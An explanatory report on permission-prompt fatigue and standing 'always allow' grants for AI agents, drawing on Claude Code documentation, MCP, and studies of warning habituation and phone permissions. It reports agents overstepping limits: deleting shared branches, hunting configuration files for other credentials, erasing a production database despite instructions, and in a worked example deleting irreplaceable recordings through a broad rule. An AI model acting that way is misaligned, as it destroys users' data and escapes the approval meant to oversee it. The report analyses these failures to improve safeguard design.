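# Permission prompt fatigue and standing "always allow" grants for AI agents

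## Agents, tool calls and the choices a permission prompt offers

An AI agent is software that lets a language model act as well as write, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending email or ordering goods. Many agents stop before such an action and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse it. Users who allow the action can usually do so once or permanently. The permanent option, often labelled "always allow" or "don't ask again", creates a standing grant, a stored permission that lets later actions of some kind run without a prompt. Users can get dozens of prompts, and they look at them less closely as the prompts accumulate, whether from habit, tiredness or lack of time. Developers call this decline approval fatigue. It makes users more likely to choose standing grants, because these stop the prompts.

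Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents as systems that combine a language model with other software to call and execute external tools. The US standards agency NIST (2026) stresses instead that agents can plan and take autonomous actions that change real-world systems. NIST lists current uses such as writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping, and notes that agents can now work for hours on their own.

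A tool is an operation that other software offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes. A tool call is one use of a tool. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, a program around the model carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request names the tool "get_weather" and gives "New York" as the location, and the result is a line of text about temperature and cloud. A request to delete a folder has the same form, with a different name and argument. Because the request and the execution are separate steps, the program can ask a person for approval before it carries out the operation.

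### Why the questions come in the middle of a task

An agent's permissions are hard to settle at the start because it chooses each action based on the last result. Asked to fix a failing test, it reads the error message, opens a file the message mentions, tries a change and runs the test again, and nobody could have written out that sequence beforehand. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with permission systems for phones and smart homes, which mostly grant access up front because the limits of what a program needs are often knowable before it runs. Agents combine tools in unpredictable ways over long sessions, and the purpose of a call can shift along the way.

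A list of approved tools would not help much either, since most of the risk depends on the arguments passed to each tool. A coding agent usually has a tool for the shell, the text interface through which people run programs by typing commands. A single entry for that tool would cover both a command that prints the date and one that erases a disk.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, of agent actions that users failed to foresee. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another session, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it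 could use. Both are examples of overreach, meaning actions beyond the task the user gave. Neither user had ruled out these steps in advance, and neither had an obvious reason to.

So the program asks for permission after the agent has proposed a specific action and before that action runs. This is the best time to get an informed answer, at least if the user reads the question. But each prompt interrupts the user, and a long task has many of them.

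### One request, from proposal to stored rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has unusually detailed public documentation, so readers can follow a single request from start to finish. Suppose a developer asks it to check that a project still works. To run the project's tests, the model outputs a request to use the shell tool with the command `npm test`.

The surrounding program first runs any hooks, small scripts that a user or an employer has installed to inspect tool calls. A hook can block a call, but according to Anthropic, a hook's approval does not override rules that forbid the call or require a prompt. Anthropic says the program then checks the command against the stored deny rules, ask rules and allow rules, always in that order. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. If a user has denied every command that begins with `aws`, a rule that allows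 one particular `aws` command has no effect.

Suppose no rule matches. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder or printing a file, without asking. `npm test` is outside that set, so in Manual mode, the setting in which the user reviews actions herself, a prompt appears. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and four answers:

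- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode.
- No.

A plain yes runs the command once. A plain no normally stops the agent's turn, but if the developer attaches a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and carries on. The "always allow" option runs the command and also writes a rule into a settings file in the project. The asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with whatever follows it, in every future session anywhere in that repository. The next time the model requests the command, the program finds the rule and runs the tests without asking the developer.

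Anthropic says that the program enforces the rules, so they don't depend on the model following them. It also says that instructions the user types to the model affect what the model tries to do, but not what the program will allow.

### Answers and modes

Most products offer some of these four answers: allow once, allow for the rest of the session, always allow, and never allow. How long an answer lasts can depend on the kind of action. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" in Claude Code is permanent for a shell command within a project but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits.

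The prompt for `npm test` has no "never" option. Its "No" refuses only one call, and a developer who wants a lasting ban has to write a deny rule in the settings. Permanent approval takes one keystroke, and it is strange for a safety control to make that easier than permanent refusal.

Other products offer different choices. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", so a lasting refusal was as easy to choose as a lasting grant. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to give it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Claude's labels were not fully reliable. With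 "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without a prompt, and the browser's log showed that the call was marked as requiring no approval.

A permission mode is a broader answer that sets in advance what happens to every call not covered by a rule. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code, and four of them match the basic approaches used across the field.

| Approach | Name in Claude Code | What runs without a prompt |
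| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ask each time | Manual | Reads, plus whatever the user's own rules allow |
| Rules only | dontAsk | Only what the user approved beforehand; the program refuses the rest |
| Automated review | auto | Actions that a second model lets through |
| No checks | bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |

Of the other two, one allows file edits without asking but still prompts the user for most other commands, and the other blocks edits until the user has approved a plan.

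Recent versions of Claude Code use automated review by default. Interactive sessions start in auto mode, so a user who wants to answer the prompts herself generally has to select Manual mode. She can also leave Manual mode without quite meaning to. The third answer to the `npm test` prompt approves the tests but also hands most of the session's later decisions to the reviewing model. One of the answers for approving a plan hands over those decisions too.

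### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, so that the makers of a calendar service can write one connector for many different agents. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits. The host is the application the user sees, the client is the connector inside it, and the server offers the tools. Under the specification's principles, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. The specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this and leaves it to the people who build hosts. It also treats "must" as binding only in capitals, and this one is in lower case. Its page on tools recommends, with a capitalized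 SHOULD, that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of the prompt open. Li and colleagues, who wrote before the July 2026 release, found nothing in the protocol that would let a user limit a decision to particular arguments or revoke it later. Two hosts connected to the same server can therefore show their users very different prompts, or no prompt at all.

### Authorization, consent and a lost folder

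The specification uses "consent" and "authorization" almost as a pair, but they mean different things. Authorization is the technical fact that the system will let an action run. Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong her, as when she agrees to an operation or invites someone into her home. Consent must meet further conditions to be legally valid.

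A user's consent and the program's authorization can exist without each other. A user who types "delete anything you like in the temporary folder" has consented to those deletions, but the program will still block the command if a deny rule covers it. Anthropic also lets teams share permission settings through a project's files, so a rule that one developer wrote can authorize commands on the machine of a colleague who has never read it. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but had treated something the user said, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), as permission for a drastic step the user had never mentioned.

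Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy an old, messy project. She chooses Manual mode because she wants to keep an eye on the agent. Over the afternoon she gets sixty prompts, many of them for short Python commands that count files, look for unused code or rename things. She reads the first dozen with some care, but by the fortieth she is pressing "yes" as soon as the prompt appears. At the sixtieth she picks "don't ask again" for Python commands, and the program stores a rule that allows `python *`.

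The next morning she opens a new session and tells the agent to finish the job. The agent writes a short script inside the command itself, so there is no new file for her to approve. The command begins with `python`, so it matches the rule and runs without a prompt. The script deletes files that no code refers to, and one of the folders it removes holds the only copies of some recordings.

If the agent had used `rm`, the shell command for deleting files, Manual mode would have produced a prompt. A rule against editing that folder would probably not have protected it, since Anthropic warns that rules about files do not apply to a Python script that opens files itself. Anthropic reports that many users set up blanket rules like hers for convenience. It classes a wildcard rule for Python with those that permit arbitrary code execution, meaning that the agent can run any program it writes. Claude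 Code suspends such rules when a user enters auto mode but keeps them in force in Manual mode.

Li and colleagues collect several real cases with larger losses. In 2025, Google's Antigravity, running in a mode that approves actions automatically, reportedly deleted a user's entire drive. In another case, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a company's production database and all its backups with a single call, without any prompt and despite written instructions against destructive operations. The developer is in a more awkward position than these victims, who were not asked for approval, because she approved all sixty of her agent's requests.

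The program treats all three of the agent's acts as authorized, but the user's consent is clear only for the first command, which she read and understood. It is less clear whether she consented to the fortieth, which she approved without reading, or to the deletion, which she never saw but which ran under a rule whose wording was in front of her when she accepted it.

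## How repeated warnings lose people's attention

Researchers studied this loss of attention well before AI agents existed, mostly using browser and phone security warnings. Much of their work concerns habituation, in which a person responds less to a stimulus after seeing it many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) with a theory from the 1970s. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and if they are similar enough, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen. After a pause, the model fades and some of the response returns, which psychologists call recovery.

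Habituation affects attention and requires no action, whereas a habit is a learned sequence of actions, such as pressing "yes" when a box appears, that people repeat because it has got them what they wanted. Habituation also happens without awareness, so, as Vance and colleagues point out, asking people about it is of little use.

### Other reasons for ignoring a warning

Tiredness weakens a person's response to everything, while habituation weakens only the response to the repeated stimulus and things that resemble it. Experimenters can therefore tell the two apart by showing people something new, because people who respond to it at full strength aren't tired.

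People also respond badly to warnings for reasons other than repetition. Someone who doesn't know what a certificate is will handle the first certificate warning as badly as the fiftieth. Divided attention is another cause. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an article from Brigham Young University's Marriott School of Business, reports that 79% of people ignored security messages that appeared while they were watching a video, and 87% ignored them while transferring a confirmation code.

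Finally, a person may read a warning, understand it, and decide that it is almost certainly a false alarm. Researchers can't distinguish this from habituation by counting how many people clicked "continue," so they have had to measure attention more directly.

### What the eyes and the brain do

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, and dropped further after that. The first drop came so early that tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

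Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people for about half an hour a day over a five-day working week, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how severe each warning was. Some of the ordinary screens were new every day, which gave the researchers a baseline for tiredness.

The average number of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point, fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Participants still rated 99.8% of the images they saw, so they kept answering while looking less at the warnings, much as the developer did with her fortieth prompt.

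Attention recovered a little overnight, with people making about 0.37 more fixations on average when a warning first appeared each day than when it last appeared the day before. The scans showed significant recovery in most of the relevant brain areas on days two to four, and none on day five. The study had a small group of people look at pictures of warnings with nothing at stake, so it is better evidence about attention than about what people would do on their own computers.

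### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. They also made the students pass a quiz on these rules and warned them that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

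Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. One group always saw the same design. For the other, the app store changed the look of the warning each time, using 16 variations, half of them animated. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the changing design rejected 76% and the group with the fixed design rejected 55%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning of the fixed design lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7%. At 4.74 warnings a day for 15 days, or about 71 warnings, those odds fall from roughly eight to one to little better than even. The developer in the earlier example got sixty prompts in one afternoon, with no overnight breaks.

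A day or more without warnings raised the odds of a correct refusal by an estimated factor of about 2.2. That estimate is shaky because it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

Another possible explanation is that the students learned the warnings were empty, because none of the risky apps did any harm. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. Vance and colleagues respond that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, so the effect can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. Their argument is weaker for the 11 points lost with the changing design, because those students may have been habituating, learning that nothing bad happened, or both.

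### Habituation to one message carries over to others

A person can also be habituated to a message she has never seen. This happens through generalization, in which the weaker response to one stimulus spreads to others that look like it.

In an early study, *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, the box in which a program asks its user to agree to something, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users agreed less often when the request was polite or the button labels made clear that the decision was voluntary. They agreed more often the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the terms people must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to judge whether users were deciding systematically or by rule of thumb. They concluded that people seemed to have become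 habituated to dialogs that leave them no real choice, and so accepted this one blindly. They inferred the habituation, because they had no record of how many licence agreements each user had clicked through. Still, the dialog's appearance changed how many people agreed, which makes it harder to treat the click as consent.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), tested the carry-over directly with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted images of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each image, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". A realistic browser warning replaced the first notification for half the participants and the fifteenth for the other half, who had already dismissed 14 notifications.

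The people who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to take the safe option, even though this was the first warning they had seen in the task. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and concluded that fatigue did not explain the result.

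The same group added two field experiments and an fMRI experiment in a follow-up with the same main title (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the carry-over can occur even when a person can consciously tell a warning from a notification, and that it is reduced when the two look different or require different responses. The follow-up strengthens the case but isn't an independent replication, and all the brain-imaging evidence described here comes from overlapping teams.

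If an AI agent uses the same permission box for every command, a user may already be habituated to it the first time the agent asks to delete a folder.

### Changing the look of the warning

One remedy is to make repeated warnings look different. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested a modest version of this in a laboratory, using a dialog that put its option buttons in random positions, so that even users who didn't read the warning had to find the right button. According to Vance and colleagues, users in risky situations ignored this dialog less often than a conventional one.

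Later designs changed the warning's whole appearance. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), by many of the same researchers as the 2015 scanning work, reports one experiment with 25 people in a scanner and another that tracked the mouse cursors of 80 people on their own computers as a stand-in for attention. In both, people habituated less to the changing warnings. The three-week field experiment then showed that this extra attention led to more refusals.

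Changing only the wording of a familiar dialog does much less to hold people's attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then altered its contents. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied how often the dialog appeared, and the share who noticed at once fell to about a third when it appeared more often. The fixed design in the field experiment had the same weakness, because its list of permissions changed from app to app but its appearance did not. Permission prompts for agents are often built this way too, with only the command changing each time.

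Changing the design also has limits. Students who saw the varied warnings still got worse at refusing risky requests over three weeks, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. The field experiment did not test how well people refuse such requests when dozens of prompts arrive in one afternoon. An animation draws attention to every prompt equally, including the many that are harmless.

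### Warnings that people do heed

The largest field study found that warnings can still be useful. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome to people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Mozilla or Google. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
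| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an imitation that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most users turned back at five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that more people clicked through, partly because they tested older designs and partly because of the laboratory setting. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

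The gap between Firefox and Chrome on certificate warnings is the best evidence that design matters, although it has several possible causes. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks was one of them. People seem to decide once and then click as often as they have to. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox and still had the higher click-through rate.

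Part of the gap may come from how the browsers stored the answer. By default, Firefox remembered an exception permanently, much like an "always allow" grant, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox, where she sees two warnings, and 90% in Chrome, where she sees ten, even though she behaves the same way in both. Stored answers can distort any approval rate in this way. Firefox users unticked the box that made the exception permanent in 21.3% of cases, so at least some of them were thinking about what they were agreeing to.

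Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with visual cues that favoured the safe choice. After its release, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, so users do not ignore everything a browser shows them.

This success is harder to apply to agents, for two reasons. First, browser warnings are rare. In Akhawe and Felt's data, the Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about a month. Even at that rate, users showed signs of fatigue. They clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the rarer ones, though the errors also differ in kind, so frequency may not be the whole cause. Second, a browser's designers know which answer they want and can make that button large and bright. The designers of a permission prompt usually don't know, because users want most of the actions an agent proposes.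 A design that pushed people towards "no" would mostly stop useful work.

Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 18.2% of malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that more technically skilled users may be more willing to take the risk, though they did not measure skill directly.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

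Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, and some of them had the lowest click-through rates. Certificate warnings were often false. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because they were misconfigured, and they accept that clicking through such a warning can be rational.

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are right to reject security advice when the time and effort of following it outweigh the losses it prevents. On this view, the fault lies with the people who give the advice, because they treat users' time as if it had no value.

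A small calculation shows how this works for permission prompts. Let *t* be the time it takes to read a prompt properly and *w* the value of the user's time. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *c* the chance that a careful reader would catch it, and *L* the loss if she doesn't. Reading is worth the effort when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t* × *w*

Suppose the developer needs 10 seconds per prompt and her time is worth $60 an hour. Reading all sixty prompts takes 10 minutes and costs $10. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful, that she would catch 80% of the harmful ones, and that each one she missed would cost her $1,000. Then reading the prompts saves her 60 × 0.0001 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $4.80 on average. Under these assumptions, she would be better off approving everything unread, and better off still choosing "don't ask again", because she would also avoid the clicks.

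These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, reading saves $48. If the loss is a folder of recordings with no other copy, $1,000 may be far too low. The developer has no good way to estimate *p*, and she can learn little from an afternoon without accidents about an event that happens once in thousands of actions. Her calculation also leaves out losses to other people, such as the customers of a company whose database an agent deletes.

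Herley's argument doesn't explain all the behaviour in these studies. In the three-week field experiment, both groups had the same reasons to refuse, yet one ended up refusing 21 percentage points more often because its warnings kept changing appearance. A person weighing effort against risk would have no reason to respond to a change in appearance. The calculation also treats all sixty prompts as alike, but a sensible user would skim the routine ones and slow down for a deletion. To do that, she has to notice which prompt is the deletion, and habituation makes her less likely to notice.

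## Phone permissions: from install screens to expiring grants

Phone makers faced the same problem before agents existed, and they dealt with it by asking each question once and storing the answer. In early versions of Android, an app could use a sensitive resource, such as the camera or the call log, only if its developer had declared the matching permission. Before installing the app, the user saw a list of the declared permissions and could either accept them all or cancel. Each installation therefore created standing grants before the user had seen the app do anything.

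### Who read the install screen

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, measured how many people looked at these lists and how many understood them. When they asked 308 Android users in an online survey what they had looked at before their most recent download, 17.5% mentioned permissions. Because people often overstate their interest in security, the researchers also observed 25 users in a coffee shop. Without revealing that they studied security, they asked each user to install a coupon app and describe what they were doing. Once the user had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

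Of the 24 people in this count, four had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed. Both methods gave a figure of about 17%, although four people out of 24 is too few for the match to mean much. Three participants said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. Another had once worried about apps knowing her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many requested it.

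Each person in the survey answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used and got 39% of them right on average. Felt and colleagues concluded that the system could help the five of the 25 participants who understood most of the permissions and had looked at them at least sometimes.

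Many of the mistakes were about scope. Android grouped permissions under large headings such as "Personal Information", and one participant thought permission to read her contacts covered all the data on her phone. When the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, only nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that sending them requires a separate permission and that the app lacks it. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and Felt and colleagues recommended making the list short enough for people to remember.

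### When the first answer becomes the rule

The iPhone already prompted users when an app first requested some kinds of data, and Android adopted a similar system with version 6.0 in October 2015. When an app tries to use the microphone, for example, the phone checks for a stored answer for that app and permission. If there is none, it shows a prompt. If the user allows the request, the phone stores that answer and applies it to the app's later requests until the user changes it in the settings.

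This design originally did not let users approve a single action, which is what a plain "yes" to an agent does. To let an app use the microphone once, the user had to give it access from then on.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how many requests one such answer would have to cover. For a week, 36 people used phones modified to record every time an app requested a protected resource. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were trivial, such as checks for a network connection. But apps also obtained sensitive data, mostly the user's location, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for a phone to show a prompt each time.

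Apps made 75.1% of all requests with no visible sign to the user that they were running, and 60% while the screen was off. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually got the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed. They objected to 29% of the requests from apps they could see and 43% of those from apps they couldn't. The most common objection was that the app didn't need the data. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

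Participants made these judgments afterwards, when refusing had no consequences, and some may have been wrong about what an app needed. Their phones also ran an older version of Android that asked for permissions only at installation, so the study has no examples of first-use answers going wrong. It does show that people judge requests by the same app differently in different circumstances, which a single stored answer can't reflect.

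### Why a good answer goes wrong later

Wijesekera and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its context. An app that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if it used the same information acceptably an hour earlier.

Suppose a user opens a map app to find a restaurant, and the app asks for her location. She agrees. The phone stores the app, the permission and her answer, but not her reason for agreeing. If the app requests her location again at three in the morning, the phone allows it based on the stored answer. She paid attention and understood the question, but the phone applied her answer to a situation she wasn't thinking about.

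The researchers' statistical models of the participants' choices support this. For requests made while the screen was on, the best model used the participant's identity, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the fit slightly worse. A first-use grant records the type of permission but not whether the app was visible. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), the same group trained a model to detect changes of context, so that users would be asked again only then.

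### How people answer prompts at run time

One advantage of run-time prompts over the install screen is that they appear when the user can often see why the app wants the data. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks and often asked for their reasons immediately after a decision. Participants approved 84% of requests. When asked why they approved a request, they said in 68% of cases that they wanted a feature that needed the permission, in 32% that they trusted the developer, and in only 10% that they wanted the screen to go away. The main reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the user could always grant it later.

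These users seem to have thought about their answers more than most people did on the install screen. Some caution is needed because people are bad at judging their own habituation, and the survey gave them a list of sensible reasons to choose from. The prompts were also rare. In a larger study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded about 21 permission decisions per person in 30 days.

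Even so, people had doubts about some of their approvals. Right after approving, Bonné's participants said in 10% of cases that they minded giving the app access. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how comfortable they would be with particular apps having particular data, without saying that the apps already had permission. In 29% of cases, the answer was "not at all comfortable". The more likely explanation for the difference is that some people hadn't understood how much they were allowing, not that they came to regret it. The later questions described the access more concretely, asking about photos, for example, where the original prompt had mentioned storage. They also included permissions granted before the study.

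Cao's study covered 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. They refused 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in Bonné's study. They refused 26.9% of the requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2% of the rest, so they still approved nearly three-quarters of the unexpected ones. The researchers asked about surprise after the decision, and people who have just approved a request may be inclined to say they expected it. When the researchers instead asked at installation which permissions an app would need, the gap was much smaller: people later refused 14.2% of the requests they hadn't expected and 10.2% of those they had. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to what people learn by using an app, which is plausible, but the order of the questions could also have contributed.

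These figures don't show how often people caught harmful requests, because the researchers didn't know which requests were harmful. An 84% approval rate could come from careful people with harmless apps or from careless people with harmful ones.

### Explanations and timing

Developers can add their own explanation of why an app needs a permission. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. These rates exclude 540 refusals that the researchers found on the explanations themselves, where many apps put a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app may never trigger the phone's own prompt. Adding these refusals to the roughly 1,800 explained requests would raise the refusal rate to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This recount is crude, since some of those people may have seen the phone's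 prompt later, but it's enough to make the original comparison unreliable.

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) offers better evidence, from an experiment with mock-ups of 30 apps. Each app had four versions, which asked for a permission either at launch or when the app needed it, with or without an explanation. Across about 1,800 decisions by 473 people, explanations made approval more likely and improved people's view of their own decisions, for example how well informed they felt. Both effects were stronger when the request came at launch. Asking when the app needed the permission also raised approvals, but it improved people's view of their decisions only when there was no explanation.

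People can feel informed without being informed, and the experiment used a standard explanation that gave a real reason. Explanations in actual apps are often worse. In the same paper, Elbitar and colleagues analyzed 2,569 permission requests from popular Android apps and found explanations for 16% of them. Only about half of those explanations gave any information beyond the fact that the app needed the permission. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025) extends this work to the wording of explanations and to websites, and raises the problem of developers using explanations to manipulate people.

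The short descriptions in a coding agent's permission prompts carry the same risk. A user in a hurry may read only the description and, if it is wrong, approve something she would have refused.

### Grants that end

Later changes to phone permissions were designed to limit the damage from lasting grants, on the assumption that users would still give them. Android 10 let users limit an app's location access to times when they were using the app. Cao's participants who had that version chose this option in two-thirds of their location approvals. The share of refusals was about the same as on older versions, so the new option seems to have replaced mostly permanent approvals, though the comparison was not controlled. Of these changes, it most directly addresses the problem Wijesekera's group found, because much of the activity people objected to happened while they weren't using the app.

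Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. Before its release, Cao's participants said they would have preferred a temporary grant for 24% of their approvals, and they were more likely to say so when they felt uncomfortable approving. But their survey answers had no consequences, whereas a real one-time grant means another prompt next time. If people used one-time grants for everything, they would again face the repeated prompts that storing answers was meant to avoid.

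Two other fixes deal with grants that the user has forgotten. Apple's iOS occasionally reminds users that an app has been reading their location in the background and asks whether it may continue. Recent versions of Android withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months. Both are useful because few people review their grants unprompted. Only 5% of the decisions in Bonné's study and 8% of those in Cao's were made in the settings menu, and in Cao's study most of the settings changes gave an app more access. Bonné's final survey gives some indirect support for reminders, because people expressed much more discomfort when a question named the app and the data it could see. However, people can get used to reminders, as they can to any other prompt.

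### What carries over to agents

One-time grants carry over easily to agents, and many agents already offer them. Reminders could carry over too. For example, a developer could get a message that an agent had run 300 commands under a `python *` rule since Monday, which the developer couldn't have known when approving the rule.

Automatically removing unused rules would help less. It would clear out rules left over from abandoned projects, but a rule in daily use would never expire. The developer in the earlier example lost her recordings the morning after she created the rule, too soon for automatic removal to help. A grant that ended with the session would have protected her, because the next morning's command would have triggered a prompt.

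Limiting access to the time when an app is in use is harder to apply to agents. On a phone, an app on the screen is a fair sign that the user wants something from it. An agent can work for hours on a task with its window open and nobody watching, so an open window is a poor guide to what the user expects. The task would be a better guide, but software can't determine a task's limits from what is on the screen.

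The analogy's more serious failure is that a phone grant covers an item on a short, fixed list of resources, while a grant for an agent's shell tool covers an open-ended set of actions. By the time of Cao's study, Android had sorted the permissions that need a user's approval into 11 groups, such as camera, contacts and location. A camera grant never lets an app delete the user's contacts, however the developer writes the code. Felt's participants struggled with a list of 134 permissions, but Android at least had a list, which its designers could shorten.

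Phones also check permissions when an app tries to use a resource, so an app needs permission to use the microphone no matter what code it runs. Claude Code's rules for shell commands instead match the text of the command, regardless of what the program does once it starts.

Contextual integrity is a theory about flows of information, so it applies to an agent that reads a user's email to book a flight and then quotes it to a stranger. But much of what agents do is change things. When the script deleted the recordings, no information went anywhere it shouldn't have.

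## How people answer an agent's permission requests

The phone studies could measure how often people approved requests, but not how often they approved harmful ones. Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code have the same limitation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

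Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking through reflexively. An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the rate at 93%. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the mix of prompts changes whenever users store new rules or the company changes which commands run without a prompt.

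### Approval rate and catch rate

A user's catch rate, the share of harmful requests she refuses, measures how well she protects herself. Her approval rate, the share of all prompts she approves, is a poor guide to it.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous request and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%. A user who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%, only a tenth of a percentage point higher, but catches none of the dangerous requests.

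Let *p* again be the probability that an action is harmful. Let *c* be the user's catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests she refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

When *p*, the share of requests that are dangerous, is tiny, the last term has little effect, and the approval rate mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user with Claude Code's average approval rate would refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, and at least 29 of those would be harmless. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any small share.

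People have good reasons to refuse a harmless command, mainly because the agent is doing the wrong thing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

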